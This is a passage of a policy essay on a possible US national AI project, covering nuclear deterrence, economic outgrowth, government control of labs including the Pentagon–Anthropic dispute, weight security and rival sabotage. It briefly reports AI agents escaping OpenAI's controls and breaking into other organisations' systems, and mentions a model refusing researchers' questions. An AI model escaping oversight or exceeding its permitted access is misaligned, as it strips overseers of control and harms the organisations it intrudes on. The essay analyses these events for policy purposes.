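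A stolen or published model gives a country automated researchers only if the country has the chips to run them. A government with the same weights as the United States but a fifth of the computing power could run about a fifth as many copies at the same speed. Theft alone might therefore not make the rivals equal, as Aschenbrenner fears it would, but it could if the thief was also willing to skip safety work that was holding the leader back.

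Some people expect that rivals will no longer be able to copy the leader's advances once AI systems do the research. A commenter in a forum discussion of Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued that no human would then know the secrets, so spies would have nobody to recruit. On this view, even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could pull away from the world if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. But the argument assumes that it would be easy to keep the AI systems themselves from leaking, which is hard to take for granted after agents escaped OpenAI's controls in 2026.

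### Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike forces, weapons that would survive a surprise attack and could then destroy the attacker's cities. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a couple of years would be enough to overcome them. He imagines sensors and drones hunting submarines and mobile launchers, and robot factories building thousands of interceptors for each missile that survived.

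Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed whether AI could undermine deterrence in *Foreign Affairs* and then on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. They said on the podcast that if it did, it could make a state "unrivalled in its capabilities to threaten, coerce and dominate its adversaries". But they think the main question is whether AI would undermine deterrence at all, and they are much more doubtful about that than Aschenbrenner is.

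Submarines are probably the hardest target. Light and radio waves travel only a short way through seawater, so hunters depend mostly on sound. The quietest submarines make less noise than the sea around them. AI is good at finding faint patterns in data, but a state would first need to place enough sensors across millions of square kilometres of ocean to collect that data.

Mobile launchers are more exposed than submarines, which matters for China because its missile submarines are fewer and noisier than American ones. A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. A truck that sets off at 50 kilometres an hour when the missile is launched could be anywhere within 25 kilometres, an area of almost 2,000 square kilometres, although roads and terrain would narrow the search. To destroy the launcher, an attacker has to follow it continuously, through cloud and past tunnels and decoys.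 AI could help a great deal, because sorting through surveillance images has long been part of the difficulty.

Missile defence would have to be almost perfect. Aschenbrenner points to Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when the defenders reportedly stopped 99 per cent of about 300 incoming weapons. Many of those were slow drones, and the few that got through carried ordinary explosives. Russia has deployed roughly 1,500 strategic nuclear warheads, and if one per cent got through, about 15 would explode.

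The political scientist James Fearon gives a more general reason for doubt in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND. A disarming strike would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right at once, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. If an attacker had to destroy 200 weapons and had an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, it would have a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all. Even at 99.9 per cent each, it would miss at least one weapon about one time in five, and each surviving weapon could destroy one of its cities.

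The chances might not be independent. If AI found a flaw that ran through a rival's whole command system, every weapon could fail together, and the attack would be much more likely to succeed than calculated above. But Fearon points out that disabling communications would work only for a time, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. The attacker also could not be sure beforehand that the flaw was real.

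Fearon's main argument is that the defender can take countermeasures even without advanced AI of its own. It can build decoys, disconnect its command systems more thoroughly from outside networks and randomize its missiles' routes. If the oceans became transparent, the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. A desperate government could hide bombs in its enemy's territory, bringing them in along drug-smuggling routes. He adds that Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, partly because it worries about American missile defences.

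Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whose work Fearon draws on, makes a stronger claim. An attacker must combine reports from many sensors into one reliable picture to find every weapon, and Geist argues that enough decoys can make this problem too complex for any computer to solve, however intelligent its software. If he is right, even a superintelligence would face this obstacle, because more intelligence doesn't supply missing information.

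Critics can reply that this view underrates what a superintelligence might invent. Fearon answers that if one may imagine any power, discussing policy becomes pointless, because the AI could also brainwash generals or presidents. An AI that powerful would be no safer in American hands, since no system of accountability could be trusted to restrain the government that controlled it. This is a good objection to arguing for a race on the basis of unlimited powers, but it does not show that AI will lack a particular power, such as the ability to track every truck in China.

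Fearon concedes that AI could weaken a state's deterrent for as long as the state left its forces unchanged. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks a large lead could make the danger real, and notes that military planners have long studied strikes meant to cripple an enemy's nuclear forces. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. A defender needs time to build decoys and move its weapons, while the attacker needs time to build sensors, drones and interceptors in huge numbers. Decoys are cheap and everyone knows how to make them, so the defender should usually finish first, though it might not if it failed to notice that the attacker's surveillance had improved.

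In conventional war, Fearon expects that whoever first exploits AI on the battlefield may be able to seize or hold disputed territory, much as Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it take Nagorno-Karabakh. He adds that AI may favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each government bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The government that cares more about the dispute may win even if its army is weaker. Beijing might well bid higher than Washington over Taiwan.

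His clearest example is North Korea. It has 7 per cent of the American population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has not stopped it from building them, despite an enormous military advantage. The plan requires much more, since China, a far stronger country, would have to give up a technology it considers vital.

If Fearon is right, an American lead could still give Washington great power over the roughly 185 countries without nuclear weapons. That might be enough to keep dangerous AI from small states and terrorists. The lead would not force China or Russia to stop, and any regime that covered them would need their agreement.

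### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson asks whether the leader in AI could become dominant without attacking anyone, by growing so much faster than other countries that it ended up with almost all of the world's output. He calls his conclusions tentative and deliberately leaves out whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

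Today a bigger economy doesn't automatically grow faster than a smaller one. Davidson thinks that could change once AI and robots can do nearly all work, because a country could then use its output to make more workers, who would produce more output, and so on. In his simplest model the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Here *Y*₀ is the economy's starting size, *t* is time in years, and *k* sets the speed of growth. Take two economies of size 60 and 40 that don't trade, with *k* at 0.001. They start out growing at 6 and 4 per cent a year. After 15 years the first has reached 600 and the second 100, so the first economy's share of the total has risen from 60 to 86 per cent. No real economy could follow this curve for long, since it reaches infinity soon afterwards. Davidson uses it to show how a modest initial lead could become overwhelming.

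He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth nearly this much. He also raises the objection that countries that trade with each other grow together. If the United States has a quarter of world output and all other countries trade among themselves, they would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before this mechanism works in its favour.

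He thinks the United States could gain a decisive lead. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. If the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's rose eightfold, from one-to-three to eight-to-three, the United States would produce a little over 70 per cent of world output. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

The arithmetic doesn't require ever-accelerating growth. Suppose a country with a quarter of world output grows by 30 per cent a year while the rest of the world grows by 3 per cent. After ten years its economy is almost 14 times as large, the rest of the world's is about a third larger, and its share has risen to 77 per cent. It passes half just before the fifth year. The result is very sensitive to how fast everyone else grows:

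| Leader's growth per year | Growth elsewhere per year | Leader's share after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 77% |
| 30% | 15% | 53% |
| 30% | 20% | 43% |
| 10% | 3% | 39% |

The third row is why Davidson worries most about diffusion, the spread of the leader's technology to others. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century partly by adopting methods that others had already paid to develop. AI could spread the same way, because the leader would have abundant mental labour while most of the world's factories, machines and manual workers are abroad. American companies would make the most money by selling advice abroad, for example to German factories on how to build robots. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would then be in Germany.

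Washington could ban such sales, but no country can make everything it needs, and the United States would have to recreate supply chains that now run through firms such as ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Davidson imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of world output would keep its share, and it could recover within weeks if its economy was by then doubling that quickly. It could therefore get better terms just by threatening a break. The threat would be much weaker if doubling took years.

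Davidson also doubts that Americans would want to impoverish friendly democracies so that their own country could dominate. He thinks a bloc of the United States and its allies might do it to authoritarian countries by extending existing export controls on chips, or that a small group might do it after seizing power in a coup. A bloc could then split. If 51 of its 100 members outgrew the other 49, 26 of the 51 might do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could prevent this, and that a single country would not have this problem because its government could stop any breakaway.

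The physical world could slow all of this down. AI can design a robot quickly, but somebody must still mine the ore, build the factory and connect it to the grid. Fearon adds that thousands of small decisions stand between a good idea for a weapon and a force that can use it, and that people will disagree about many of them. An economy 14 times the size of America's today would need about 60,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, roughly twice what the world generates now, if its electricity use grew in proportion. The figure might be much lower, because American output has grown for years with little extra electricity. But an economy of data centres and robot factories would probably use more power per dollar of output than today's does.

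Whether one state can gain a decisive lead depends most on how fast machines can copy themselves. Davidson values the world's productive capital at about 400 trillion dollars. In his example, a company that starts with one trillion dollars of capital and has nine months before rivals catch up would have to double its capital every month to outgrow the world. He had estimated that capital would double about once a year after AGI arrived, although he later thought faster doubling more plausible if a software-driven intelligence explosion came first. A government that starts with a quarter of the world economy could grow much more slowly than the company and still outgrow the world, but even one doubling a year would give other countries time to respond.

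A country that gained a decisive lead might be able to make it permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and Davidson suggests that a country with a temporary lead could claim most of the rest by settling the solar system first. If countries claimed energy in proportion to their economies, a leader with 90 per cent of world output would keep that share after its technology stopped improving. If the first to arrive could take nearly everything, the leader's share would rise further. He doesn't try to settle which is more likely.

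Producing most of the world's output would not by itself enable a state to make a nuclear rival obey, either. The United States made about half of the world's manufactured goods during its atomic monopoly, and it still could not stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. Economic dominance would give Washington a great deal to offer or withhold. To achieve it under the assumptions in the table's first row, the government would have to stop its companies from selling their best technology abroad for most of a decade.

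## Whether a government can build, secure and run such a project

The US government would need control over American AI companies to hold a lead for years and to keep them from selling their best technology abroad. It owns none of the leading developers, and in November 2026 it was still in court with one of the largest, Anthropic, over what the armed forces could do with the company's models.

Barnett and Scher name three ways to set up a national project: nationalize the existing developers, start a separate government effort, or form a partnership with the companies. They add that a government could begin with the modest aim of protecting the American lead and turn to a full project later. Control could therefore grow gradually, through soft nationalization, without anyone deciding on a takeover.

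### From contracts to ownership

Governments have the least control over AI companies as customers. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies, including Anthropic. Aschenbrenner models the project on the Pentagon's relationship with firms like Lockheed Martin, but Lockheed makes about three-quarters of its sales to the US government and can hardly refuse it. Anthropic's annual revenue, projected from its sales at the time, was $14 billion in February 2026 and more than $47 billion in May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). Even if the Pentagon had spent the whole $200 million in one year, that would have been 1.4 per cent of the February figure.

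New laws could let officials supervise the companies more closely. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants, and AI laboratories could have them too. Congress could also require a licence for very large training runs, which would let the government stop a dangerous run without managing the company.

Part-ownership is a further step. The government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, and a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that lets the president veto certain decisions. In June 2026 President Trump said it might also take stakes in AI companies (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes*, 2026). Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further, and Anthropic stayed out. The Financial Times then reported that Sam Altman had floated giving the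 government a 5 per cent stake in each leading AI company (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026).

A 5 per cent stake in a company worth $2 trillion would be worth $100 billion, but it would bring the government income and very little control. It might also make the government less willing to order a pause, since a pause would lower the value of the public's shares. A golden share suits a safety plan better. Kim, in *AI's power boom needs a public safeguard*, reports proposals for one that would give governments a veto when public safety is threatened.

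The Defense Production Act, passed during the Korean War, lets the president give orders to private industry. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates its well-tested powers from its doubtful ones. The government routinely puts its own orders ahead of everyone else's. It can also make companies accept contracts, and allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions the president thinks necessary. Presidents have hardly used the allocation power since the 1950s, so nobody knows how far courts would let them take it.

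The act's reach depends largely on whether the company already makes what the government demands. If the government wants an existing model on new terms, the act's broad wording about conditions supports the demand. If it wants a company to retrain a model to remove its safeguards, that looks like a new product, which the act doesn't clearly cover. In 2016 a federal magistrate judge refused to make Apple extract data from a locked iPhone, though the government was relying on a weaker statute. A company could also claim that a retraining order compels speech, because its training decisions express its values. When Rozenshtein wrote, the act's latest extension ran only to September 2026, so a project that relied on it would need Congress to keep renewing it.

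The act does not let a president merge competing companies. It does give them some protection from antitrust suits if they cooperate voluntarily for national defence, so a merger would probably begin with their consent. According to Inc. Russia's October 2026 summary of a report by The Information, Altman described three possible futures to his staff: an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, a single body modelled on the physics laboratory CERN that would bring the big AI laboratories together, and one developer so powerful that it stops supplying computing power to the rest. OpenAI had not chosen among them.

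The US federal government ran the railways without owning them from the end of 1917 until 1920, paying the owners for their use and then returning them. A similar arrangement would let the government pool the laboratories' chips and staff during an emergency, and Congress could set a date for it to end.

Outright nationalization would almost certainly need an act of Congress. Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so. The Constitution also requires the government to pay owners fair compensation. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Google DeepMind would be even harder to buy, because Google uses its models throughout the rest of its business.

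A crisis would change the price of taking over AI companies. In September 2008 the government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac within days, replaced their chief executives and acquired the right to nearly 80 per cent of their shares. It could do this because both companies were close to failure. If AI companies' shares collapsed, a takeover might become cheap at about the time the companies could no longer fund the work needed to keep the American lead.

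### What a national project could buy

The usual models for a national project are the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. In its most expensive year, the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4 per cent of American national income, equivalent to $122 billion in an economy the size of America's in 2025. At the height of Apollo, NASA's entire budget was about 0.8 per cent, or $244 billion on the same basis. These figures come from *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), an analysis for Epoch AI.

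Berg and Ho suppose that the government spends the larger sum every year for three years, four-fifths of it on hardware, and that each year's money buys 30 per cent more computing power than the last. In a single 100-day training run, working at 40 per cent of their full speed in low-precision arithmetic, the chips would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. A different method, which projects Nvidia's sales and assumes that most American AI chips go to the project, gives the equivalent of about 27 million Nvidia H100 chips and 3 × 10²⁹ operations.

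Berg and Ho's main estimate is that the project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027. That is about 500 times as many as the largest known run when they wrote and 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's. A run that size would come about two years ahead of the trend. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think that is feasible, because companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027 and the government could put the project first in the queue. They also suggest requisitioning electricity from nearby plants under the Defense Production Act, but the legal basis for that is weaker, because Congress let the act's requisition powers lapse in 1953.

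The estimate's main weakness is that it treats training as a matter of chips and power. Developers must also run smaller experiments before they risk a huge run, and more money can't easily speed those up. A war over Taiwan might prompt the project but also cut off its chips. Berg and Ho acknowledge both problems and don't predict that the project will happen.

Private spending has since overtaken that of Berg and Ho's hypothetical government. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). That is roughly 2.4 per cent of the national income figure that Berg and Ho used, six times the Manhattan Project's share at its peak and three times NASA's. The sum includes the companies' data centres abroad and their ordinary cloud business, and it is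 split among rival projects, so the largest single AI effort gets much less. Even so, states are clearly no longer the only ones that can pay for frontier AI.

A state could still pool the chips, which four competitors can't do. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling would give the largest project four or five times as much computing power and bring progress forward by about a year, even with no extra spending. But those chips also serve customers. If the government took most of them for a 100-day run, a large part of the economy would lose most or all of its AI services during that time.

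The state might also have to pay for secrecy. Companies can afford these investments because they expect to sell what they build. A project that kept its best models away from foreign buyers, or from everyone, would lose some of the sales that were supposed to finance it. Replacing all of Anthropic's revenue at the May 2026 rate would cost the government $47 billion a year, almost two-fifths of a Manhattan Project at its peak. The government would probably need to replace only part of that, because Anthropic could keep selling older models, but it might also have to replace revenue at several other companies.

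### Protecting the weights, the ideas and the people

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, identifies 38 ways to steal a model and defines five levels of security according to the kind of attacker each should stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Skilled professionals looking for easy targets |
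| 3 | Cybercrime gangs and insiders |
| 4 | Leading states' intelligence services in their routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable states when the theft is a top priority |

Aschenbrenner expects Chinese intelligence to make stealing the weights its highest priority, so a state trying to secure the world would need security level 5. Nevo and colleagues judged that no developer could reach that level yet, and that doing so would take years and help from government security agencies. They thought companies could take many measures sooner, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a few tightly controlled systems and giving fewer people access.

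Anthropic said it had added more than 100 security controls when it introduced stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. These included limits on how fast data could leave its most secure systems, which make it slow to copy a very large file. The standard was meant to stop criminals and most other non-state attackers, but not the most sophisticated insiders or state intelligence services that specifically targeted the company. This puts it around level 3 at best.

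*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further and claims that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory. Outsiders can't check this. The weaker claim, that the laboratories could not keep out a determined intelligence service, is enough for Aschenbrenner's argument and is much better supported.

Protecting the weights is not enough, because people carry the methods in their heads. In October 2026 police arrested an OpenAI software engineer, a Saudi national, on allegations that he had hidden a recording device in one of the company's offices. *Trump Admin, US Businesses 'Need To Be Wary' Of AI Espionage* (Frudd, 2026) reports that staff often used the room for confidential meetings about products, strategy and work with the government. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the case showed why the United States had to win the race.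 It more directly shows that laboratories need the kind of counterintelligence that governments have and companies mostly lack.

Governments also lose secrets. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union so much information that its first bomb was nearly a copy of the American one. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, took a vast number of files from the National Security Agency, and in 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the agency's hacking tools. Others used one of those tools in attacks that did billions of dollars of damage. Model weights are at least as hard to guard as those files, since a model has to run on thousands of chips to be useful. A state project would probably be more secure than today's companies, but it would be rash to plan on keeping a secret for longer than the Manhattan Project did.

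Strict vetting would also shut out many of the people the project needs. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degrees in China, and 37 per cent in the United States. Many of those educated in China have become American citizens or would like to. But a project that hired only people with security clearances would start without a large share of the country's talent, and some of those it rejected would go to work for China. The Manhattan Project faced a similar choice and employed refugees such as Enrico Fermi, who was legally an enemy alien when he began.

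Pay is an easier problem. Most federal salaries stop at about $200,000 a year, while Altman said in 2025 that Meta was offering some of his researchers more than $100 million. But the government can use contractors, which can pay more than the civil service, as it did when the University of California ran Los Alamos. A harder problem is that the staff might not come at all. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. A government can seize a data centre and the model in it, but if the engineers resign, nobody there will know how to improve the model.

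### What Washington did in 2025 and 2026

American policy began with the assumption that private companies would win the race. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, contains more than 90 proposals, mostly to remove regulation, speed up construction of data centres and power plants, and sell American AI to allies. It encourages companies to publish open models. It also proposes highly secure data centres for military and intelligence use, which a national project would need, but it does not propose such a project or a single leading developer.

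The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order that November, is meant to speed up research on problems such as fusion energy and new materials. The Department of Energy is to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with AI models, and leading AI companies have signed up as partners. The order likens the mission's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's, but nothing in it directs the mission towards superintelligence. The mission could still grow into a national project, since it has trained staff, secure sites and experience of guarding nuclear secrets.

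In June 2026 the government found that it could shut down a leading model in a day. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to keep two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". Taken literally, the order covered foreign researchers on Anthropic's own staff. The company could not separate foreign nationals from its other users, so it disabled both models for everyone. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to the Congressional Research Service.

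These 18 days are the best evidence that the American state could stop a domestic laboratory. A government racing to build advanced AI would need that power, and so would one trying to halt development. The episode also shows the harm a clumsy intervention can do. Other countries reportedly renewed their efforts to depend less on American technology, and some analysts complained that the department was opaque about how it decided to lift the restrictions.

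Over the summer, agents built on the companies' models broke into other organisations' systems. The administration then moved towards supervising the industry, while still promising not to slow it down. In the White House accord of 29 September, the companies committed to voluntary safety principles that Trump called "morally binding". On 4 October he put Clayton in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", the Associated Press reported in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Fortune, 2026).

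The Force is an advisory committee with 120 days to report on the risks of AI, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. Under its charter, it must also consider whether laboratories should have a legal duty to tell the government about break-ins and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that Clayton said the public wants the government to be "the cop on the beat". His models are the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve, which supervise private firms rather than run them.

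In November the Justice Department set up its own task force to protect American AI from theft and misuse. Novak's *DOJ Launches 'Super Intelligence' Task Force Because Apparently We're Still Doing This* mocks the terminology and points to a more important change that week, when the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Some Democrats had already objected that Congress had not authorized the Super Intelligence Force. The new majority could create a legal basis for supervision from January 2027, but it has little reason to give this president a national AI project.

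Aschenbrenner predicted in *Situational Awareness* that fear in Washington would lead, "slowly at first, then all at once", to a government project. That fear came roughly when he expected. So far it has led to committees, a voluntary accord and discussion of mandatory reports, but his forecast allows until 2028 for the project to start.

### The quarrel with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the closest thing to a test of government command over a frontier laboratory. The Pentagon had originally agreed to a contract that barred the use of Anthropic's Claude models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that, within 180 days, all the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to give up the two limits, saying that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous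 weapons and that mass surveillance violated Americans' rights.

On 24 February Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim replied that Congress had passed the act for emergencies and national security (*Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*, Senate Banking Committee). According to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped the threat by 27 February and chose to exclude the company instead. Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth declared it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally keeps for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Rozenshtein had already pointed out that the two threats conflicted, since the label treats Claude as too dangerous to use and invoking the act treats it as too important to do without.

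Hegseth relied on two statutes, and the courts ruled differently on each. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority asked only whether the decision was reasonable. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), it accepted evidence that Claude had refused to answer some researchers' questions at one agency, and it did not require Anthropic to have intended harm. The dissenting judge thought the statute did require malice.

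The majority also thought it significant that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send it updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The same is true of almost any AI supplier, so if the ruling stands, the government will have strong leverage over every developer that wants to sell to it or to its contractors. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

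The Pentagon's complaint is reasonable, since no army wants software that may refuse an order in the middle of an operation. Emil Michael, its technology chief, asked who is in a defence department's supply chain "besides weapons developers". But the Pentagon could have bought from another company, and by May it had agreements with eight others for its classified systems. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that Hegseth had announced his decision first and found the reasons afterwards. They also warned that companies will stop building safeguards if the Pentagon can blacklist them for any safeguard it dislikes. Several of them served Democratic presidents and may have had political reasons to object, but the warning follows from the ruling regardless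 of their motives.

For a national project, the most telling result is that the government never got Claude on the terms it first asked for, though it could ban the model from its own systems and frighten some contractors away from it. The armed forces still used Claude in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed, Freedom Bunker reports, citing CNBC. Anthropic's revenue more than tripled between February and May. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) had predicted that Washington would want willing partners for an American-led project, because begrudging ones would be of little use. The dispute supports that prediction.

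This case also counts against Aschenbrenner's confidence in government control. He wants the government in charge partly because he trusts its checks more than a chief executive's judgement. Here the chief executive refused to let a machine he considered unreliable choose whom to kill, and the government treated his refusal as a security risk. The courts, one of the checks Aschenbrenner relies on, blocked part of the government's response and let the rest stand.

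### Whether the state should take over

The left has its own case for nationalization, which has little to do with China. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs should not control it when people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives are at stake. A public owner could stop a product launch without worrying about the share price and would, at least in principle, owe the public an explanation. But Ackerman objects to concentrated power, and nationalization would give that power to an administration that he and many of his readers distrust.

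A government could also own the infrastructure that AI companies use without owning the companies. Kim's precedent is the Tennessee Valley Authority. In 1921 Henry Ford offered to buy government factories on the Tennessee River and lease the dam that powered them. Congress turned him down and later created a public corporation that sold cheap electricity to the region. A similar body could own computing power and electricity supply and rent them to AI developers on conditions. It could refuse to power a reckless training run without having to design models itself, which is what governments would do worst. But AI chips become obsolete in a few years, compared with decades for a dam, so the authority would need large appropriations for as long as it wanted to influence developers this way.

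Those who would keep the state out argue that private companies built the American lead by competing with each other, and that a single project would try fewer ideas and depend on one set of managers to notice mistakes. American governments have also had little practice at running large industries in recent decades. State ownership has opponents in both parties. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the libertarian senator Rand Paul and the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer both oppose the government stakes in companies taken under Trump.

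*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) offers a compromise based on nuclear technology and space launch, in which the government ends up controlling the strategic uses of a technology and leaves the underlying science and much of the business alone. This is harder with AI because, while a reactor and a bomb are different objects, the same model can find flaws in a bank's software to repair them or to break in. To control the dangerous use, the government must control access to the model, as it tried to do with Mythos 5.

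Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme of 2020, is probably a better guide than the Manhattan Project to what the US government does well. Officials promised to buy vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked, backed several companies at once, and used the Defense Production Act to get them scarce supplies, while the companies did the research. The first vaccine was ready for use in December, seven months after the programme began. A similar programme for AI could pay for security, buy safety research and move AI companies' data centres to protected sites while leaving the companies private.

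Such a programme would do less than Aschenbrenner wants, since the companies would still compete and the government could not use their lead to pause development on its own authority. Congress could give it that power by passing a law that bound all the companies. If an intelligence explosion left no time to pass such a law, the president would have to improvise with an old statute, a supply chain label or an export order, and the people who understood the models would be free to leave.

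## Whether rivals would sabotage or attack the project first

If Washington organised a national project, rival governments would have to decide whether to let it finish. Katzke and Futerman expect a rival with nuclear weapons to consider an attack if it believes that superintelligence would be decisive. Such a rival would still weigh what it would lose in a war against what it could expect from peace, and it might look for a less damaging way to stop the project.

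### Why a falling rival might fight

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided, so some bargain is usually better for both than fighting. James Fearon, a political scientist who doubts that AI could disarm a nuclear power, argued in a 1995 article that rational governments might still fail to reach such a bargain, partly because of the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can promise to treat its rival well, but nothing will force it to keep that promise once the rival is too weak to object. Robert Powell, another political scientist, argued in 2006 that the danger of war is greatest when power shifts far and fast, because the rising state can't offer enough now to make up for what the falling state will lose later.

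Suppose a leader and a rival dispute something worth 1 a year for ten years, and the winner of a war takes all that remains. The rival has a 0.5 chance of winning a war now, but a 0.1 chance next year, when the leader's AI will be ready. Each side loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins.

If the rival fights now, it has an even chance of winning and can expect 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. If it waits, the leader can give it at most 1 this year, which is the whole of this year's stake. Next year the rival's chance of winning would be only 0.1, so a war would be worth 0.1 × 9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to it, and the leader would have no reason to give it more than that over the remaining nine years. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.8 to the rival, so it attacks.

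Both sides would have done better by splitting the stake evenly for ten years, which would give each of them 5. They can't, because the leader could break the agreement after a year. Aschenbrenner's offer of shared benefits and noninterference has the same weakness.

Nuclear weapons change the result by making war far more destructive. If war would inflict losses of 4.5 on the rival, fighting now is worth only 0.5 to it. The leader can offer up to 1 this year, and the rival will accept anything above 0.5, even though it can expect nothing afterwards. In this example, losses above 4 are enough to keep the peace, but on terms close to surrender for the rival.

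The speed of the shift also matters. If war again costs 0.1 but the rival's chance of winning falls by only five points a year, a war next year would be worth 0.45 × 9 − 0.1 = 3.95 to the rival. Peace this year would be worth up to 4.95, slightly more than fighting now, so the leader could offer the rival enough each year to prevent a war.

To attack, the rival must also think the project is likely enough to succeed. Suppose war costs 2, and the rival's chance of winning stays at 0.5 if the project fails. Fighting now is worth 3 to the rival, and it prefers this to the leader's best offer only if it thinks the project has more than a one-in-five chance of success. If war costs 3, the threshold rises to one in three. Real governments don't know any of these numbers, but the example shows why Beijing's beliefs about superintelligence could matter as much as the technology.

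### Sabotage as a form of deterrence

A government that feared a rival's AI project could act against it without going to war. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, bases its strategy on this possibility. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies. Schmidt's think tank had already called for the United States to have options against rivals' AGI systems. The paper added that rivals would have the same options against the United States.

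The three authors call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the condition in which neither nuclear superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. They expect states to climb a ladder of increasingly severe measures:

1. They spy on the rival's project.
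2. They sabotage it covertly, for instance by corrupting a training run.
3. They attack it openly with cyberweapons, which might destroy chips or cut the power supply.
4. They bomb data centres.
5. They threaten or attack targets that have nothing to do with AI.

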